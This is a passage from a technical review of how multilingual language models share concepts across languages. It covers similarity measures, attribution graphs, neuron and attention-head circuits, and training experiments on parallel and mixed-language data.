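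Wong and colleagues found that English, unlike the other languages, had few features specific to it, and that removing them changed almost nothing. They suggest that English is entangled with the model's general concepts. The result fits a concept space that is biased towards English better than one that treats English like any other language, but we would also expect it if the model translated everything into English.

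### Why raw similarity misleads

Researchers often compare languages by calculating the cosine similarity between a model's activations for a text and for its translation. This similarity can be high even when the model's representations of the two languages share little, because a model's activations tend to lie in a narrow region. One sign of this is Ren and colleagues' finding that even unrelated texts mostly have positive inner products.

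Suppose every activation contains the same common part, with a squared length of 9, and a part specific to the text, with a squared length of 1. If the specific parts for 얼음 (Korean for "ice") and "bread" are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the whole activations is still 9/10 = 0.90. If the specific parts for 얼음 and "ice" have an inner product of 0.5, the similarity for that pair is 9.5/10 = 0.95, which would make them look nearly identical. Subtracting the common part changes the two similarities to 0 and 0.5. This makes the difference between the pairs much clearer and shows that the specific parts for 얼음 and "ice" match only partly.

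More elaborate measures have similar problems. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 54 short reasoning problems in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They compared the forms using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the average activation and then measures whether texts that are similar in one form are also similar in another. Between the three human languages, CKA peaked at 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.75 in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained mainly on English.

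A high score for GPT-2 XL is suspicious, and one explanation is the small number of problems. With only 54 texts and activations of 1,600 numbers, most pairs of texts may be about equally dissimilar. The pattern of similarities will then look much the same in every language, whether or not the texts correspond across languages.

Yuan and Su also measured how strongly the distances between activations correlated with the form of a problem and with its reasoning. Across the five models, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.53 for form and 0.10 to 0.20 for reasoning. So the same activations could support a claim of strong similarity between languages or a claim that form matters most. They then averaged the activations for each type of reasoning over all six forms and kept the ten directions in which these averages differed most. The correlation with form nearly disappeared along those directions.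 A model can therefore represent form and meaning in the same layer but mostly in different directions.

The most useful control is to shuffle the translations, so that each English sentence is paired with the translation of a different one. Any similarity that remains comes from what texts generally have in common. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used this control for English and Mandarin. They grouped activations into clusters of any shape instead of looking for directions. Such clusters can capture concepts that a sparse autoencoder might miss.

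For each sentence, they calculated the share of its content in each cluster. To measure the overlap between a sentence and its translation, they took the smaller of the two shares in each cluster and added these up. For example, if an English sentence is 50% in cluster A and 50% in B, and its translation is 30% in A and 70% in C, the overlap is 0.3. They averaged the overlap over 5,000 translated pairs and every layer, and compared it with the average over 200 shufflings.

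| Model | Overlap, true translations | Overlap, shuffled | Difference | Largest difference in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

GPT-2 learned little Mandarin, so its near-zero difference is expected, and it suggests that the measure does not show sharing where there is none. Llama and the Qwen models, which learned from more languages, share some clusters beyond chance. Qwen3 32B has the highest overlap before the control is applied, but most of that overlap also occurs between unrelated sentences, so with the control it shares the least of the three Qwen models.

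A sentence and its translation can have more similar representations than a shuffled pair for reasons unrelated to concepts. A question and its translation both end in a question mark, and both versions of a sentence about 1945 usually contain the number, while a shuffled pair often shares neither feature. Matching the shuffled sentences for length, punctuation and numbers would help. Running the same comparison on an untrained model with random parameters would also help, since any similarity there would come from the tokens and the model's design rather than from anything it had learned.

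The results also fit poorly with the account in which languages share representations in the middle layers. The difference was largest in the first quarter of every multilingual model, and peaked as early as layer 2 in Llama. Specht and colleagues used another language model to label the shared clusters. Clusters labelled as sharing meaning were prominent in the early layers, but much of the sharing was in unlabelled clusters. The clusters also left out more than half the tokens in a typical layer. Languages may therefore share representations in the middle layers in a form that this method captures badly, such as the directions that concept patching relies on.

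Sharing also did not increase with size among the Qwen models, although Grosse and colleagues found that cross-lingual influence grew with size. Both results can be right, because influence also depends on error signals. Larger models might be better at turning a shared concept into words in each language, even if the concept is no more widely shared.

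## Do models carry out the same computation in every language?

Models mostly seem to carry out the same computation in different languages when they answer short questions about word meanings. Researchers who trace the steps between a prompt and its answer find that models use many of the same middle-layer features across languages, then use late features to select a word in the right language. Models share less of the computation across languages when they predict small grammatical words such as "of", and in some languages they make only weak use of steps that other languages share.

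### Why shared steps matter

A model can represent a concept in the same way in two languages but process that representation differently in each. Suppose a model's middle layers represent ice in the same way in English and Korean text. One later neuron might respond to that representation only in English text and help to produce "floats", while another responds only in Korean text and helps to produce 뜬다, the Korean for "floats". The model would have learned that ice floats separately in each language, and comparing its representations of ice would not reveal this.

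Influence between two texts depends on the factor $a\cdot a'$ from the gradient calculation. For the weights that pass on the output of a layer's neurons, $a$ and $a'$ list how active each neuron is on the two texts, so only neurons active on both contribute to the inner product. An English page could therefore influence the Korean answer through these weights if the two languages used the same neurons to get from ice to floating, but not if they used separate ones.

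### Tracing a computation

Lindsey and colleagues traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that stands in for the model's feed-forward layers. It has 30 million features. Each feature reads the activation $h_\ell$ entering its own layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$z_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}h_\ell+b_{enc}^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat m_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le\ell'}W_{dec}^{\ell\to\ell'}z_\ell+b_{dec}^{\ell'}.$$

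Here $z_\ell$ lists how active the features in layer $\ell$ are, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the feed-forward output of layer $\ell'$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any token. This lets the researchers list the active features and calculate how much each contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove weak contributions and group features with related meanings by hand to produce an attribution graph.

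The graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so it is a hypothesis about how the model works. To test it, the researchers change groups of features in the original model and observe how the output changes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes.

### The opposite of "small"

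One of these cases is the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is", with equivalents in French and Chinese. The answer depends on an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language. The graphs suggest that the same features represent the operation and the operand in all three languages. In French, for example, the model splits *contraire* ("opposite") into several tokens, and the early layers combine these to activate multilingual features. The model gets from "small" to "large", and other features track the language of the prompt and help to select "large", *grand* or 大.

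The feature groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after weak contributions were removed. A feature must be active to appear in a graph, so half of the features active in all three languages contributed substantially in all three. The model therefore uses the same main steps in each language but does not rely on exactly the same features.

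To check that the three parts are separate, the researchers changed them one at a time.

| Part changed | Location of the features | Replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the end of the prompt | Features for synonyms instead of opposites | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, at the word for "small" | Features for the heat of "hot" instead of the size of "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
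| Language | First few layers, at the end of the prompt | Features that detect a different language | The opposite of "small" in that language |

The replacement features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts, yet they also worked in French and Chinese. Earlier patching experiments had moved a concept such as "book" between languages. Changing the operation shows that an instruction about what to do with a concept can also move between languages.

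The researchers had to make the synonym features six times as active as they were on an English prompt asking for a synonym. That could push the model into a state it never normally reaches. However, the output switched at about four times the normal level in every language. If French also had a separate route for finding opposites, the French answer would probably be harder to change.

The graph does not show how the model gets from "small" to "large". The features for opposites seem to work by changing which earlier tokens the attention layers read, but the method copies the attention pattern from the original model and treats it as fixed. The experiment on the operation shows that features from English can control this step in all three languages, but not whether the same parts of the attention layers carry it out in each.

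English also has an advantage when the model chooses a word. The multilingual features for saying "large" have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on features specific to one language. Features for an English quotation mark promote "large" mostly indirectly, by suppressing other features that would make the English word less likely and its equivalents more likely. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features are multilingual but that English is the default output, a view close to that of Wendler and colleagues in the dispute over whether models think in English.

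The case can't show how the model came to share the step across languages. As with the concept of density, the model could have learned the step from English text and used translated sentences only to connect the French words to it.

### Overlap on whole paragraphs

To find out how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on a wide range of topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. For each version they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the text. Then, for each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one:

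$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|F_1\cap F_2|}{|F_1\cup F_2|}.$$

For example, if 300 features are active on the English version and 260 on the French one, and 140 are active on both, the overlap is 140/420, or 0.33. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which serves the same purpose as shuffling the translations.

Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more across languages. Specht and colleagues instead found the most sharing in the first quarter of each multilingual model, but they compared clusters of whole activations, whereas transcoder features describe only what the feed-forward layers compute.

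Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script. Cross-lingual influence also grows with model size. But the feature comparison involves only two models, each with its own transcoder, so differences between the transcoders may explain part of the result.

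Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, that the overlap is also greater for longer texts. One possible reason is that longer texts accumulate weak, accidental activations that happen to match. Another is that the model understands a passage better as it reads more of it.

To distinguish between these explanations, they compared single sentences from English and French paragraphs. The overlap was usually higher for the last sentence than for the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, and lower when they were unrelated. Both results favour the second explanation, since accidental matches should be about as common in first sentences as in last ones. However, the result for unrelated paragraphs could have a simpler cause, because opening sentences tend to do similar things, such as introducing a topic. In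 any case, overlap figures from texts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

### Training with and without English

Researchers can control a model's mix of languages if they train it themselves. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of the models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text. The other languages shared the rest equally, so at 90% English each had 2.5%, or about 89 million tokens. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

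The researchers trained a transcoder for each model and measured how multilingual each feature was. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active passages that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l.$$

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is split evenly between two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. If 60% of the passages are in English and 10% are in each of the other four languages, the score is 0.76.

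In all four models that included English, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Languages can therefore share features without English as an intermediary. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Every model had learned from several languages, so the multilingual text could have produced the sharing.

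The score has two weaknesses as a measure of shared meaning. A feature for numerals could be active in all five languages and score close to 1 without representing any concept of interest. The researchers also weighted features by how often they were active, so a few very common features can dominate a layer's average. This may explain part of the score's fall in the late layers, where some features are active on most of the text in one language.

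Four smaller models, with only four layers each, did not show the rise and fall. Scores were similar across their layers, and the researchers suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But these models were also trained on different text, a collection of synthetic short stories called TinyStories, with the same stories translated into all five languages. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of depth, and results from the TinyStories models can't show whether languages would share features without translated text.

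Attribution graphs provide a more direct test. For the prompt "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", groups of multilingual features appeared in the middle layers in all five languages. When the next word was a preposition, as in "It was a piece" or the French *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"), the features were mostly language-specific. This agrees with Schut and colleagues' finding that models often process small grammatical words differently from nouns and verbs.

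A few features in the late layers largely control the output language. Some are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. When Harrasse and colleagues set the features for one language to zero and added those for another, words in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but getting the exact word usually took further changes. The researchers had changed Claude's output language through early features. The small models had similar early features only in certain contexts, such as after an opening quotation mark.

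### When a language does not reach the shared step

The same models help explain why a model can perform differently across languages even when those languages share features. When asked for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English answered incorrectly in Arabic. Its Arabic graph lacked a group of features connecting men with women, which most of the other languages used. In the model trained on 50% English, the Arabic graph included this group. Adding the missing features to the 90% model made it answer correctly in Arabic, so it could use them in Arabic but had not activated them.

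Harrasse and colleagues think that two processes compete on this prompt, one that finds the opposite and one that repeats "men". To correct wrong answers, they strengthened the first and weakened the second, trying multipliers of up to 30 in each direction. Such strong changes show that the features can produce the right answer, but they don't show that the model would have used them with slightly more Arabic training.

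Part of the problem arises before the shared layers. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, was trained on equal amounts of each language, but it used an average of 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. The Arabic tokens also matched meaningful parts of words much less often. The first few layers therefore had to reassemble words before they could process their meaning. Across languages, the features needed for the answer activated more weakly when words were more fragmented (correlation −0.82).

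Training on an English page might improve a shared step that Korean prompts barely activate, which would hardly change the model's answers in Korean. Fine-tuning the small models on Arabic, Chinese or German mostly changed features in the late layers, so a model may improve in a language mainly by getting better at expressing shared concepts in it.

### Finding the same parts without a transcoder

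Any result from a transcoder could partly reflect how the researchers trained it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Researchers have often considered neurons too hard to interpret for this purpose. Earlier comparisons gave poor results partly because they used the output of a feed-forward layer, which mixes its neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the base model's behaviour on a test of English grammar.

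To repeat the experiment on opposites, they asked for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, which gave 54 prompts. They then looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer separated one kind of prompt from the rest. For example, a neuron specific to Hindi would nearly always contribute more on a random Hindi prompt than on a random prompt in another language.

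They found hundreds of neurons for particular languages, and tens of neurons for concepts such as "hot" and for broader attributes such as temperature. The language neurons occurred throughout the model but were most common in the last layers. The concept neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the attribute neurons were only in the middle. One neuron in an early layer responded to words for "cold" in both German and Spanish. This arrangement is similar to Claude's, even though the model and method are different.

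The larger number of language neurons doesn't mean that most of the computation is specific to one language. Every token in a prompt provides evidence about the prompt's language, while the "hot" and "cold" prompts differ by only one word. Each language also had only six prompts, so some neurons may have separated the languages by chance.

Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that represented opposites in general or controlled the output language. In a separate task about US state capitals, adjusting one neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state. Finding an opposite may be spread over many neurons, or it may depend mainly on attention, as the experiments on Claude suggest.

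### Subject–verb agreement

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject, using six models from five families and 29 languages. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with its subject in the tested cases, as in Spanish *yo meto* ("I put") and *tú metes* ("you put"). The verb does not change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English it changes only in the third-person singular, as in "she puts".

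In the Spanish example, the prompt names the verb, gives a pronoun and ends with *met*, so the model has only to choose the ending. The experimenters run the prompt with *yo*, but replace the output of one head with its output from the prompt with *tú*. Write $\Delta$ for the model's score for *-es* minus its score for *-o*. The effect of the head is

$$M=\frac{\Delta_{patched}-\Delta_{yo}}{\Delta_{t\acute u}-\Delta_{yo}}.$$

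If $\Delta$ is 4 with *tú*, −4 with *yo* and −2 after the replacement, the head accounts for a quarter of the difference. The researchers repeated this for every head to map which ones were important, then correlated the maps for different languages within each model, ignoring the sign of each effect.

The average correlation between languages that change the verb was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the pronouns and the direction of the replacement. Most pairs of languages had positive correlations, so closely related languages do not explain the result. But the correlations varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the models also handled agreement differently in some languages.

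In languages such as Swedish, the two pronouns take the same verb form, so there is no difference between endings to recover. To include these languages, the researchers instead measured how much each replacement raised the score of the correct form. By this measure, languages that change the verb still resembled one another more than they resembled those that don't. In all six models, English was more similar to the languages that change the verb when its own verb needed the third-person ending than when it didn't.

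Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share attention heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. But noise could explain part of the difference. If changing the pronoun doesn't change the verb, replacing a head's output may have little effect, and two maps of small, noisy effects will correlate weakly even if the model does the same computation in both languages. Running the experiment twice in each language, with different verbs, would show how reliable each map is.

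The researchers also examined what the shared heads do by calculating how much of each head's attention went to the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. Heads that were important in two languages divided their attention very similarly in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. But these three numbers describe a head only crudely, and most heads will look alike if most of their attention goes to the rest of the prompt. On average, 69% of attention went there in languages that change the verb and 76% in those that don't.

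Sharing showed no consistent trend with model size, unlike the feature overlap in Claude. In BLOOM, a multilingual model with published checkpoints from different stages of training, sharing generally increased as training went on. Influence scores for the finished model may miss the documents that caused this increase.

The study examines only attention heads, not feed-forward layers, and its prompts resemble entries in a grammar book more than ordinary sentences. The researchers also kept only the examples that the model got right, so the results do not cover languages or verbs it struggles with.

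### Shared components with different signals

Overlap between the circuits for two languages is weak evidence of shared computation if the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model. When the circuits consisted of whole components, such as attention heads, the overlaps in Gemma 2 models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 with one method. A task about logic and a task about tracking names had identical circuits. The overlap was never above 0.12 when the circuits consisted of neurons.

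The evidence from neurons and features is therefore more convincing than the evidence from attention heads. The heads that Gidi and colleagues found might copy information from a pronoun for many purposes besides agreement. The researchers' comparison with languages such as Swedish partly addresses this, but a better test would also include an unrelated task in the same language. If agreement in Spanish shared more heads with agreement in Finnish than with arithmetic in Spanish, the sharing would be specific to agreement.

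The same component can also carry different information in different languages. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) therefore compares both the components and the signals they pass to one another. The task was to track names. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something away, the model should predict that Mary receives it. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts with the same sentence structure grouped together regardless of language, which suggests that some signals are shared across languages.

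Within those groups, the prompts also separated by language, although Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the others. Across six pairs of languages, the circuits differed more when the languages were less closely related. Korean and English are not related, so they may share fewer of these signals than the European languages used in many of these experiments do.

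## Does the shared space come from translated text?

Training experiments suggest that most of the shared space does not come from translated text. Models with over a billion parameters come to represent two languages similarly even when researchers add no translations to the training text, or filter out nearly all the documents that mix the two languages. Translated text does make the representations of individual words more similar, and models translate badly without it.

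### Sharing without shared words

Researchers first studied this in multilingual BERT, an encoder that learned from Wikipedia text in 104 languages. After fine-tuning on a task in English, it could often do the same task in other languages, although its developers had not trained it on sentences paired with their translations. One early explanation was that tokens shared across languages, such as numbers and names, pulled the words around them into a common space.

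*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) tests whether transfer between languages depends on shared tokens, using an artificial language called Fake-English. The researchers created it by adding a large constant to the code of every character in English Wikipedia text. This keeps the grammar and content of English but leaves no characters in common with any other language. A model trained on Fake-English and a real language could still transfer a task from one to the other, and losing the shared tokens made very little difference.

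In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) found that tasks transfer between languages even when the text in each language comes from a very different domain. Transfer therefore does not require text about the same subjects, which Wikipedia articles in different languages often cover. The languages only had to share some parameters in the encoder's top layers. Encoders trained separately on single languages also had similar geometry, and the researchers could align their representations after training. They concluded that joint training produces this alignment automatically.

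*How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) reports that transfer between languages got worse as they shared fewer layers, especially for less closely related languages. Transfer fell to chance when each language had its own token vectors and its own bottom six layers. This fits the idea that languages share representations because they have to use the same limited parameters. It could also mean that separate lower layers pass activations to the shared layers in incompatible forms.

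Accidental translations in web text may still contribute to the shared space. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examines accidental bilingual text in the training data of PaLM, a large Google model, and its role in the model's ability to translate. Testing the effect of translations therefore requires control over the training text.

### Adding translated sentences

Leino and Tiedemann trained four models from scratch on English and Finnish, two unrelated languages. Each model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and was trained on 200 billion tokens, about 80% of them English. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text, depending on the model. The researchers presented the pairs in 60 formats, such as a request to translate a sentence followed by its translation.

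They compared the finished models in five ways. When they reduced each sentence's activation to the two directions in which activations vary most, English and Finnish sentences overlapped heavily in the middle layers of all four models. Cosine similarity was less useful, since translations were more similar than random pairs in all four models and also in an untrained model with random parameters. This may be because names and other shared tokens start with the same vectors in both languages.

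A third measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), looks for a direction in the English activations and one in the Finnish activations along which translated sentences correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of directions and averages the correlations:

$$\rho=\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the correlation for the $i$th pair of directions. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for directions that account for more of the activations. The score peaked near 0.7 in all four models, well above the scores for the untrained model and for shuffled translations.

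However, a high PWCCA score does not guarantee cross-lingual influence. PWCCA ignores rotations, and a rotation can reduce the inner product between the representations of a sentence and its translation to zero.

Comparing neurons avoids this problem because a neuron active in both languages is the same part of the model in each. The researchers measured how well each of a model's 132,096 feed-forward neurons distinguished Finnish sentences from English ones, on a scale where about 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also used steering vectors to make the models continue 200 English stories in Finnish, and had another language model rate the continuations from 1 to 4 for coherence with the story. If the Finnish concepts were rotated copies of the English ones, adding a fixed vector could not convert one into the other, and the continuations would have little to do with the stories.

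| | No parallel data | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that barely distinguish the languages (0.55 or less) | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Neurons specific to Finnish (0.9 or more) | 496 | 423 | 398 | 437 |
| Neurons specific to English (0.9 or more) | 317 | 274 | 243 | 279 |
| Coherence of ordinary Finnish continuations | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.03 |
| Coherence when steered from English to Finnish | 2.32 | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.46 |

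Steering lowered coherence by 0.58 points in the model without added parallel data and by 0.57 points in the model with the most. The number of neurons that barely distinguish English from Finnish was also almost the same in every model. By these measures, the model without added parallel data shared as much between the two languages as the others did.

There were two exceptions. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, steering harmed coherence least in the model with 5% parallel data and most in the model with none, so translations may speed up sharing early on. PWCCA showed no such difference. The model without parallel data also had more language-specific neurons at most thresholds, but the model with 5% had more than the model with 2%. Some of this variation may be chance, because there was only one model for each amount. Leino and Tiedemann also question the measure,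 because the number of these neurons fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it in all four models.

### Hidden translations in the comparison

To keep the subject matter similar, Leino and Tiedemann took 5% of every model's training text from the collection of translated sentences. The model without parallel data may therefore have learned from some sentences and their translations, in separate training sequences. The comparison shows that placing a sentence next to its translation makes little difference, but Leino and Tiedemann did not test a corpus in which no sentence has a translation elsewhere.

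The researchers also did not remove accidental translations from the web text, and they say these might explain their result. In a similar collection of English, French, German and Spanish web text, about 2% of the text was bilingual and 14% of that was parallel. At the same rate, the model without added pairs would have learned from roughly 560 million tokens of translated documents, or about 0.3% of its training text. If that small amount is enough to produce a shared space, adding more would change little.

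### Removing documents that mix languages

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* provides the estimate above and tests what happens without these documents. The researchers trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English and either French, German or Spanish. For each pair, they trained one model on ordinary web text, one on the same text without bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents put back, and one with only the code-switched documents put back. Code-switched documents use both languages without translating between them, as a forum discussion might.

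To find bilingual documents, they estimated the language of each sentence and scored how mixed each document was, using the entropy measure that Harrasse and colleagues used for features, but without the scaling. They then had a large language model check whether documents scoring above 0.1 were bilingual and sort them into types. In the French data, many of the parallel documents came from online dictionaries, travel sites and doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages.

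The researchers measured translation with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a reference translation. They also used two question-answering tests in which the question and passage are in different languages. The model answers in the language of the question in XQuAD and in the language of the passage in MLQA.

| Test | Ordinary web text | Bilingual documents removed | Parallel documents restored | Code-switched documents restored |
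|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| XQuAD (% exact answers) | 30.4 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| MLQA (% exact answers) | 21.7 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| Choosing how a German text continues (% correct) | 34.8 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

Removing the bilingual documents more than halved the translation score, and restoring the parallel ones brought most of it back. Restoring the code-switched documents helped much less, although there were five times as many of them as parallel documents. The removal also lowered XQuAD scores by about a tenth, and they stayed lower throughout training, while MLQA scores rose slightly.

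The researchers report that reasoning and understanding hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models did poorly on several of these tests to begin with. For example, accuracy on French paraphrases fell from 52.6% to 47.9%, and guessing would give about 50%. Each question was also in a single language, so a model could have answered the German ones using only what it had learned from German text.

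Their comparison of activations is more informative. For each of 3,000 sentences and 2,000 single words, they checked whether the most similar activation in the other language belonged to the correct translation.

| Layer | Sentences, ordinary text | Sentences, bilingual documents removed | Words, ordinary text | Words, bilingual documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
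| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

This test compares activations without rotating them first, so it comes closer to measuring the similarity that influence requires. At layer 12, removing bilingual documents barely affected sentence matching but lowered word matching by almost 14 percentage points.

Shared tokens could explain some of the successful matches, because the test sentences probably contain names and numbers, and all four languages use the Latin alphabet. Their presence alone can't explain the matches, since the same tokens were present at layer 0, where matching almost always failed. But names might have more weight in later layers. Repeating the test with Korean, or with sentences without names or numbers, would help show whether shared tokens contribute.

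Some translations must also have survived the filter. A document with about 2% of its text in the second language scores just under 0.1, so a 500-word English page could pass with a ten-word German sentence and its translation. The filter judged whole sentences, so it would probably miss a remark such as "the German word for ice is *Eis*". Such remarks may have been enough to connect some common words.

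### Recognising a meaning and producing a translation

The two experiments are compatible if representing a meaning similarly in two languages is a different ability from translating between them. Leino and Tiedemann measured only how similarly the model represents meanings. Translation also requires the model to switch languages at the right moment and choose an exact word.

The models trained without bilingual documents had trouble with both. When asked to translate English into German, they wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the models trained on ordinary text. Most of their other answers were in English. This makes sense because training on single-language pages doesn't teach a model to switch to German after an English sentence.

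Even when these models did write German, their translations had a BLEU score of 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the models trained on ordinary text. The lower-scoring translations usually kept the basic meaning but lost details. One left out "immediately" from "The students should receive a grant immediately". Another translated "kids" as *Familie* ("family") in "He's a hero to his kids and his wife".

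The second example shows how sentences can match well when words do not. A representation that doesn't distinguish children from family is still good enough for finding the right translation among 3,000 sentences, since few of the others will be about a hero and his wife, but not for choosing *Kinder* over *Familie*. Three of Leino and Tiedemann's measures, as well as their neuron scores, average activations over a whole sentence, so they could have missed a similar loss of precision in the model trained without parallel data.

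English pages about ice could help a model answer a Korean question about ice even if the model could not translate them, because it does not need to switch languages to answer in Korean. But the loss of precision could still matter, because influence is calculated by adding up the similarity between individual tokens in the page and the answer. If the activation for 얼음 (Korean for "ice") were only roughly similar to the one for "ice", the English pages would have less influence on the answer.

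Neither experiment calculated influence scores. The models and data from the mixed-language experiment are public, so others could score the influence of the same English documents on German queries in the models trained with and without bilingual text. This would directly test whether influence falls sharply without parallel data, as the translation-alignment explanation predicts.

### When sharing appears during training

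In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues applied concept patching to 26 checkpoints from EuroLLM's training to test whether the model first learned separate representations and later merged them. Patches averaged over several languages already worked well at early checkpoints. Patches made from English alone had an early advantage, but only when the output was English. This is evidence against a long first stage in which each language has its own concepts.

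The first EuroLLM checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, so the researchers could have missed an earlier stage of that kind. EuroLLM's early sharing might also depend on its parallel data. The researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 7B, a model trained on English text that contains other languages only by accident. Patching also worked in this model for translation into English, though less well than in EuroLLM, and it improved gradually during training.

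In the last 10% of EuroLLM's training, the parallel data covered many language pairs, and translation improved, especially for less common languages such as Estonian and Finnish. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new parallel data helped these languages align with the shared space. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% and reduced the share of English, so the improvement could have other causes.

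In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner and colleagues looked much earlier in training. They saved their nine-language model every 185 million tokens, up to about 37 billion. Early on, the model often copied a word from the prompt instead of translating. At first it tended to repeat a word from one of the examples, and later it more often repeated the word it was supposed to translate. At the peak, 56% of its answers were copies.

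To find out when the middle layers were ready, the researchers replaced layers 10 to 15 of the finished model with the same layers from earlier checkpoints. With layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, the model translated 90% as accurately as the finished one, and with layers from 25 billion tokens, 98% as accurately. The unmodified checkpoints did much worse, so the middle layers seem to have been ready before the model could use them fully. Some of the improvement may have come from the finished outer layers compensating for immature middle ones, but the result still suggests why later checkpoints of other models already show sharing.

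The researchers also estimated how much accidental parallel data the training text contained. Between 0.9% and 1.6% of sentences had a likely translation in language pairs that included English, and between 0.2% and 0.6% in other pairs. These rates stayed about the same throughout training, so the model was seeing translations while sharing developed. However, the researchers' search would also count matching sentences from unrelated pages.

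If the model learned translations from seeing a word near its translation, it should learn to translate words sooner when the pair appears together more often. The researchers counted how often each word and its translation appeared within 150 characters of each other, and how often each word appeared overall. Together, these counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated a word correctly, and the count of nearby appearances accounted for a little over a third of that.

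However, each count stopped when the model first got the word right. A word learned late had more time to build up a high count, which could hide a benefit of seeing the two words together. Counting appearances per billion tokens would be a fairer test.

The study also examined how translated sentences would affect copying and translating. It used ExPLAIND, a method that divides the change in loss at a training step among training examples and groups of parameters. The researchers wrote simple English sentences containing the test words, used translation software to produce versions in other languages, and added these to real training batches in the calculation. For each group of parameters, they then compared two effects:

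$$D=\Psi_{copy}-\Psi_{translate}.$$

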